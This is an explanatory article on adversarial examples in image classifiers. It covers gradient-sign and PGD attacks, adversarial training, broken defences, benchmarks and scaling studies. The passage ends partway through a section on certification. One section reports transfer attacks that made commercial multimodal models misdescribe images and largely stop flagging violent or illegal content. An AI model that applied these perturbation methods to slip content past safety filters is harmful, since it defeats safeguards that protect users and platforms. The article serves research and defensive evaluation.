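# Adversarial examples in computer vision, and whether robustness to pixel changes is enough for safety

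## What an adversarial example is and how one is computed

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known cases come from computer vision. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled correctly. They changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet labeled the new picture a gibbon with high confidence.

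Many researchers study such failures. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, and on defences against them, posted between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work on images aims to keep a model's answer correct when no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. This property is appealing largely because researchers can state it exactly and test it with little effort. It is less clear how far it supports a claim that a system is safe. A model whose answer is stable near one image may still fail against an attacker who will try whatever works, and even resistance to such an attacker would not guarantee that a whole system, such as a vehicle steered by camera, never does something unacceptable.

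### Pixels, loss and gradient

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files commonly store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

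An image classifier is a function f that takes an image's pixel values as a list x and returns a score for each class in a fixed set. The class with the highest score is the model's label for the image. The scores also depend on the model's parameters θ, the numbers (often millions) that training adjusts.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and high when it does not. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes with each number it depends on. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters θ and moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

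An attacker holds θ fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture this gradient, written ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value slightly will raise the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. With about as much computation as one training step on one image, the attacker learns whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

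### The narrow definition and the broad one

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network return a label l of their own choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest change r that makes a neural network give an image the label l is hard to do exactly. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a changed copy that the network got wrong and that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of quite different photographs, the network labelled every changed copy "ostrich". They had expected that a network that copes well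 with new photographs ought to give the same answer for slightly changed copies of them, since a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows. The narrow definition of an adversarial example comes from this work: a slightly changed copy of an input, where the model gets the original right and the copy wrong.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories of adversarial examples that start with deep networks, and trace the first attacks on learned classifiers to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

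Biggio, Corona and colleagues published a gradient attack months before the Szegedy paper, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Their algorithm follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score and, whenever the altered input moves beyond a maximum distance from the original, projects it back to that limit. They used it to turn a handwritten "3" into an image that a linear classifier classified as a "7". They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Because removing content can corrupt a PDF, they allowed the attacker only to add keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The additions didn't have to be invisible, because the file only had to keep working as malware.

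Cases like this fit better under the broad definition popularized by OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper, concedes that the field has no agreed definition, and argues for the broad one. His example is a phone photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material". He had looked for an odd setting that would fool the model, and he had changed no pixels. Goodfellow also stresses the word "designed", so an input that was meant to fool a model still counts if it fails. Otherwise, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition.

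Writers still disagree on the definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad one, while NIST currently describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample. Much of the later dispute over whether small-perturbation research is relevant to security depends on which definition a writer uses.

### Norms and budgets

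The narrow definition needs a meaning for "slightly". Write the altered image as x + δ, where δ, the perturbation, is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each pixel value. A norm condenses that list into one number. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker's change may have. With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 8/255, the attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 levels. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so it limits the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by about half its range or change every value by a little over two levels.

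These numbers are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses ℓ∞ with 8/255 and ℓ2 with 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ with 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Any such budget is meant to be small enough that no change within it alters the correct label.

Goodfellow gives a practical reason for keeping the changes small. Testing a model on images from outside a dataset requires correct labels, and paying people to label each attacked image is slow. If the change is small enough, the original image's label still applies. On this account, the change doesn't have to be invisible, and the limit on its size, ε, should be as large as possible without altering what the picture shows. A limit above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards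 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every value by that much can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

Suppose that near x the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the pixels. Then a perturbation δ changes it by the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and +ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Wherever gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and wherever it is negative the best choice is −ε. Only the signs matter:

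x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It requires one gradient computation per image. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits legible. The error rate rose to 99.9 percent for a simple one-layer classifier and to 89.4 percent for a deeper network.

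A linear model shows why a faint change can do so much damage. Suppose the model gives a 32×32 colour image x the score s = w·x + b, where a positive score means "ship" and a negative score means "frog". Each of the 3,072 weights in w is either +0.01 or −0.01. Let ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314.

To push the score down, the attacker moves each pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01 = 0.000314, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96.

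If every value instead moves by the same 8 levels, but up or down at random with equal probability, each contribution is as large as before. About half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, so the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017. If the score began at 0.5, a standard logistic model would give "ship" a probability of 62 percent, and the random change would barely alter that probability. The worst-case change would lower the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39 percent, changing the label to "frog".

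For n pixel values and weights of size m, the worst case moves the score by εmn and random signs move it by about εm√n. The ratio between them is √n, whatever the budget and the weights:

| Image | Values (n) | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 colour | 12 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 | 3.5 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

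A model for larger images would probably have smaller weights, so the shifts in the bottom row should not be taken literally, but the ratio does not depend on the size of the weights. High dimension helps the attacker because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so changing more pixels uses up no more of the budget, and each change adds to the score. Random noise does not benefit in this way because, in thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to w. The gap is just as large under the ℓ2 norm. With a budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation moves this model's score by about 0.28 and a random one of the same length moves it by about 0.005, again a factor of 55.

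Real networks are also much more vulnerable to adversarial changes than to random noise. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial copies of digit images for a small network with two hidden layers. The root-mean-square change in pixel values was 0.058 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the network misclassified every copy. Random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors. Training with noise helps only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random ±ε added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 percent of gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4 percent for a network trained without noise.

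Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are nearly linear. Their reasoning was that designers choose components that behave almost linearly, since such networks are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test whose results went against this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at boundaries, and the test was whether an image and its gradient-sign copy lie on the same piece. They did not, and the networks were markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This is a serious problem for the strict form of the explanation, but less of one for the arithmetic about dimension, which needs only that many small pushes in a well-chosen direction add up. The result also suggests that a single straight step will often miss the worst point within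 the budget.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, projection is simple clipping: any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away. (The attack raises the loss, so "descent" looks like the wrong word. The name comes from treating it as descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

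*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10: ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, ten steps and a random starting point inside the budget. With these settings, a pixel value might start 3 levels above its original. Three upward steps take it to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. If changes to the other pixels have by then flipped the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step lowers it to 6, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

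In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label, computes the loss for that label, and changes the image to lower it.

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images computed against the model as it learns. The network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly. With the perturbation budget fixed at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1 percent under the one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent under twenty steps.

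In principle, more searching could keep finding points with higher loss indefinitely. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a few images. They found that the runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that this experimental evidence cannot rule out isolated points with much higher loss that PGD never reaches.

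### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. Whether a real attacker would have them is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error or one specific error. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get into a building by fooling face recognition needs to be mistaken for a person who has access. In most research on images, the adversary's capabilities are defined by a norm and a budget.

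Carlini and colleagues argue that unless researchers state which attacks a defence is meant to withstand, their claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Critics must also test the defence against the attacks it is meant to withstand. If researchers claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack that defeats it may show that the defence has limited practical use, but it does not refute their claim.

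Attacks are usually classified by what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, and a black-box attacker has none. Some researchers let a black-box attacker send the model unlimited images and see its output probabilities, while others allow no queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following an old rule in cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box attacks under the same budget, but the reverse does not necessarily hold.

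An attacker without access to a model's gradient can often use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples carry over between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Among six digit classifiers, between 2 and 87 percent of the examples built for one also fooled another, depending on the pair.

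Attackers can make an attack computed on one model more likely to work on another. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target detector, and evaded the target almost as often as they had with full knowledge of it. Liu and colleagues (2016), whose results Goodfellow reproduces, computed each perturbation against four ImageNet networks at once and tried it on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0 and 6 percent. Those perturbations were large, with a root mean square of about 17 levels per pixel value, so these accuracy figures do not apply to a budget of 4/255.

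### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Research papers report two accuracy figures for a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that the model labels correctly under every perturbation δ in the allowed set.

Nobody can compute a neural network's robust accuracy exactly at any useful scale, because there are far too many perturbations to search and the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find perturbations that change the labels of some of those images. A published figure therefore depends on the attack used as well as the perturbation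 budget.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy, for ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, two of which are refinements of PGD. On about 18 percent of the test images, the model is correct on the original but wrong after an attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. For the 75 percent that it still classifies correctly, the four attacks found no adversarial examples within that limit, but some may still exist.

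## How well models now resist small pixel changes

### Training against the attack

The models at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard got there by adversarial training, which changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss low on average over the training images:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over pairs of an image x and its label y. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low at the worst point within the budget around each image:

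minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender's optimization problem contains the attacker's, and in practice the training program alternates between the two. It takes a batch of images, holds θ fixed and runs PGD on every image, typically for ten steps. Then it holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts θ slightly to lower the loss on them, using the original labels. Because this changes the model, the program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

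The linear ship-or-frog classifier from the previous section shows the effect of adversarial training. Its worst perturbation moves the score towards the wrong label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the inner maximum can be calculated without a search. Training in effect penalises each weight by ε times its size, and shrinks a weight towards zero unless its pixel value gives strong enough evidence about the class to outweigh the penalty. The classifier becomes steadier, but it also loses weak cues that helped it on unaltered pictures.

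Deep networks have no such shortcut, and the search takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robustness also improves with larger models and with far more training images than CIFAR-10 contains, so researchers have recently trained models on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images from image generators. Many developers use a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on attacked images against performance on clean ones.

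### Defences that hid the gradient

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high if the attack searches badly.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Measured robust accuracy is therefore close to clean accuracy. But an attacker can still push a value near a rounding threshold to the next level by changing it by 8/255, and can estimate which of these jumps do harm by computing the gradient as though the rounding were absent. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them.

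Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used steps, such as rounding, that have no useful derivative. Others randomised the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Others repeated computations so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. Using attacks adapted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on pixel changes that the defenders had chosen. Four of the seven fell to 0 percent accuracy when tested without added adversarial training.

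The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its full range, in line with what its designers had claimed.

The same paper lists symptoms that should have made the defenders suspicious. A one-step attack should never beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. Random guessing within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so if it doesn't always succeed, the attack is flawed.

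A defender could pass all these checks and still have tested too little. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. They call for adaptive evaluation, in which defenders ask why their method might stop the known attacks and then use the answer to design a new one. Defenders have a harder task than critics because they must make a credible case that no attack works, while a critic needs to find only one that does.

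By 2020 most defenders had at least nominally accepted the advice to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from major conferences whose designers had attempted such tests, and circumvented all of them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

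A later defence looked convincing even though it was weak. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them by a rule called CrossMax that limits the influence of any one layer. It seemed to reach high robust accuracy without adversarial training. When an attack on this model started from a blank image and optimised for "cat" with no limit on the changes, it produced an image with cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the model relied on the features people see.

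Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Its accuracy was 61.8 percent under AutoAttack and 54.0 percent under plain PGD with 500 steps. Changing the attack to work around the CrossMax rule lowered accuracy to 32.6 percent, and averaging over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5 percent. Further tuning reduced it to about 11 percent. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9 to about 14 percent. A sample of 100 images leaves an uncertainty of a few points, much less than the fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

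An existing check would have caught the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues altered the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack originally used to test the defence. It found one only 60 percent of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples in the unaltered model was weak evidence that there were none.

The first version of the critics' attack also had a bug, which Fort found. It ran several attacks in succession and applied the size limit to each one's change from the previous one's output, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now takes only a thorough application of known ideas. They name adversarial training as the exception among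 defences without proofs, which have a long record of failure.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Before 2020 each research group chose its own attack, number of steps and test images, so a higher robust accuracy could mean a better defence or a weaker test. AutoAttack removes most of those choices. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes its designers' description of it as "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent". AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses the model's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it may succeed against a model whose gradients are masked.

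RobustBench also fixes the test images, the norm and the perturbation budget. Even small departures from this setup can change the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped the FAB attack as too weak to affect the result and used a quarter of the test images, and its accuracy figures were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

AutoAttack is a fixed test, so it cannot be adapted to each defense, and its score of 61.8 percent for "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how far off it can be. It is much more reliable for adversarially trained models, on which different attacks give similar results. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for most of their measurements because it took less computation, and such figures tend to be only about one point above AutoAttack's. A leaderboard score therefore deserves more trust when the model's robustness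 comes from adversarial training than when it depends on a new mechanism.

### Where the leaderboard stands

Bunzel collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in 2026 and compared their clean accuracy with that of undefended models. The baseline can be either the best undefended model of any design or one of the same or a similar design. The second baseline is fairer to adversarial training because robust models often use older architectures.

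| Test | Models | Average clean / robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost, similar design (points) | Clean accuracy lost, best undefended model (points) | Most robust model, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 / 53.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 93.6 / 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 / 76.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 95.5 / 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 / 32.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 75.1 / 44.8 |
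| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 / 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 78.8 / 62.1 |

Each loss is an average over all the models in its row. About half of the matches by design are approximate, because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact architecture. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the other losses change by half a point or less.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47 percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which was a good result at the time. The leading model now reaches 75 percent under essentially the same limit on pixel changes. But it misclassifies about 6.4 percent of unaltered images, compared with 0.5 percent for the best undefended model. Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

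Robust models lose less clean accuracy on larger photographs than they used to. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6 percent clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4 percent. Bunzel reports that the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, so no model had been added for about two years.

### Whether scale would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computation, which has solved many problems in machine learning, would solve this one too. In hundreds of training runs, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. The networks trained on each picture essentially once, so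 the results show the value of fresh data.

To these results they fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D images:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The constant E remains however large both become. Lower-quality generated images raise both B and E, so a flawed generator limits the final result even if it produces unlimited images. Two other fitted formulas led to similar conclusions.

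According to the fits, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same computation, gained about one point of robust accuracy. The study's best model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 percent robust accuracy, about three points above the record at the time, and 93.68 percent clean accuracy.

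Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. They put human performance at about 90 percent too, and estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors of the time. Their own best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends a fitted curve across almost nine powers of ten, and a small error in an exponent would change it greatly. The estimate also assumes the 2024 method. It is good evidence against simply scaling up that method, but it doesn't apply to better training algorithms, which Bartoldson and colleagues recommend looking for.

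To explain why the ceiling is below 100 percent, the researchers examined the images. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those attacked images, and the three people then labelled the unaltered versions. The people's accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent, which implies that they correctly labelled about 64 percent of the 2,629.

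For roughly a tenth of the attacked images, people no longer saw what the label described. Some of these images showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly showed the wrong thing. One picture labelled "horse", for example, had changed enough that people disagreed with the label. A stricter count accepted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By that count, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3 percent of the test set. The model and most of the people made the same mistake on 39 percent of those. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

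Published scores therefore somewhat understate how good the best models are, since a model that labels an image "deer" is marked wrong even when the altered pixels now show a deer. Most of the shortfall remains after correcting for this, with a gap of 17 points. The agreement between the predicted plateau and the human score is also weaker support than it seems. The images were designed to fool one particular network, not people. Attacking a more robust network would produce different images, possibly with more changes that people can see. The human score also comes from a small sample of three labellers, all from the research team.

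Larger models and more training data seem to help against cruder changes, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible alterations such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Failure rates were about 13 percentage points lower for models with ten times the parameters, and about 3 points lower for models with ten times the training data. None of these alterations was computed from a model's gradient, so the result is only indirect evidence about small optimised perturbations.

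### Commercial models that accept images

Leaderboard models are small and specialized, but most people who now give an image to an AI system use a multimodal model, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. The strongest multimodal models are commercial products whose parameters outsiders cannot see. An attacker can still compute a perturbation on freely available image models and hope that it also works on the commercial ones.

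Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, computed the perturbations using three open models, without querying the commercial ones. Each attack aimed to make a commercial model describe a source image as though it were an unrelated target image. To score an attempt, they had the commercial model caption both the attacked image and the target. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. Matching a specific target is harder than causing any mistake, so a failed attempt may still have produced a wrong description.

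With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the attack succeeded 47.7 percent of the time on average across six commercial models. Success rates ranged from 25 percent on Kimi K2.5 to 59 percent on Qwen 3.5, with Claude 4.6 at 40 percent and GPT-5.4 at 52 percent. The six-model average rose to 67.3 percent at 12/255 and 81.4 percent at 16/255. On a wider group of ten models, the average at 16/255 was 77.1 percent. The best earlier attack succeeded 34.3 percent of the time at 8/255, so the better attack added about 13 points on the same models.

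Besides disrupting captions, the attacks made the models worse at answering questions about the pictures. Average accuracy across six of the models fell from 60.7 percent to 16.1 percent. Nie and colleagues also asked two newer models to flag images with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3 percent of the unaltered images and 9.1 percent of the attacked ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7 percent to 1.0 percent.

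A second study supports the general picture, though exact success rates vary between studies. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used 100 image pairs at 16/255 and set the threshold for success at a similarity of 0.3. Without querying the target model, they succeeded on 93 percent of pairs for GPT-5, 81 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human judges agreed with the automatic scoring on 93.7 percent of 300 samples, so the scores are not just an artefact of one language model grading another. But when both teams ran an older method, FOA-Attack, on Claude 4.6 at 16/255, Nie and colleagues recorded 50.2 percent success, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recorded 20 percent despite their looser threshold. The choice of images and open models evidently affects the results a great deal, so rankings of commercial models by these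 rates are not yet very reliable.

These budgets are larger than the 4/255 customary for ImageNet, and 16/255 is four times as large, which makes the attacks easier than those on RobustBench. But the attackers here had no access to the model, which makes attacks harder, while attackers on RobustBench have full access. A success rate near one half at 8/255 is therefore a poor result for the defenders.

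### Letting a model reason for longer

Writing out reasoning before answering, which might be expected to help a model catch its errors, showed no clear benefit in two studies. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found no reliable improvement. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 percent of the time with no reasoning and 70 percent with high effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 60 percent of pairs with extended thinking and 64 percent without it, a difference too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

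Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text-based attacks. It helped less with images. On a set of attacked pictures, extra reasoning lowered the attack's success rate against an OpenAI model only from 46 to 39 percent.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image, and they argue that adversarial training gives it that ability. To test this, they compared three related open models: LLaVA-v1.5 with no adversarial training, FARE with a little, and Delta2 with a lot. They used 200 images that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool commercial chatbots. The table shows each model's accuracy when answering at once and after step-by-step reasoning.

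| Model | Clean images, at once → with reasoning (%) | Attacked images, at once → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

On attacked images, the gain was statistically significant at the 1 percent level only for the two adversarially trained models. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a far larger model without such training, rose only from 27.0 to 27.5 percent. In a separate experiment, McDonald and colleagues found that a model built for long reasoning gained significantly from thousands of extra words of reasoning only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

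This is consistent with the finding that reasoning did not protect commercial models, though nobody outside the companies knows how much adversarial training those models have had. It also suggests a weaker version of the claim that computation improves robustness. Reasoning added about ten points for FARE and Delta2 on both attacked and clean images. It seems to have made them better at recognising objects generally, and adversarial training let that improvement carry over to attacked images.

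The same paper reports a test closer to real resistance, in which attackers had full access to the models. The extra computation came from repeating, up to five times, an instruction to trust a text description over the picture. At a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool Delta2 from 25 to 63, but the average for LLaVA-v1.5 rose only from 6 to 7. The attack takes longer but still succeeds if the attacker can run enough steps.

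McDonald and colleagues leave adversarial training of the largest models to future work, and they don't recommend it for every model, because it can hurt performance on ordinary inputs. In their results, for example, the undefended LLaVA-v1.5 with reasoning classified 82.0 percent of the clean images correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for the heavily trained Delta2 with reasoning.

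## What a robustness certificate proves

A failed attack does not prove that a model's label is stable, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate does so for one image. It is a proof that the model f gives an image x the same label under every perturbation in a stated set S:

for every δ in S: f(x + δ) = f(x)

There are far too many perturbations to try one at a time, so the proof has to cover the whole set at once.

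Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed pixel change would alter the label. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack.

### Verifying a network

The linear ship-or-frog classifier described earlier gave the picture a score of 0.5. Changing every pixel value by up to ε lowers that score by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × ε = 30.72ε. The score therefore stays positive for any ε below 0.0163, which certifies the label "ship" for all changes of up to 4 levels per value.

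Deep networks are harder to certify because they are nonlinear. Many apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each intermediate value z. This function is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. A verifier computes, layer by layer, a range for each intermediate value that holds for every perturbation in the set.

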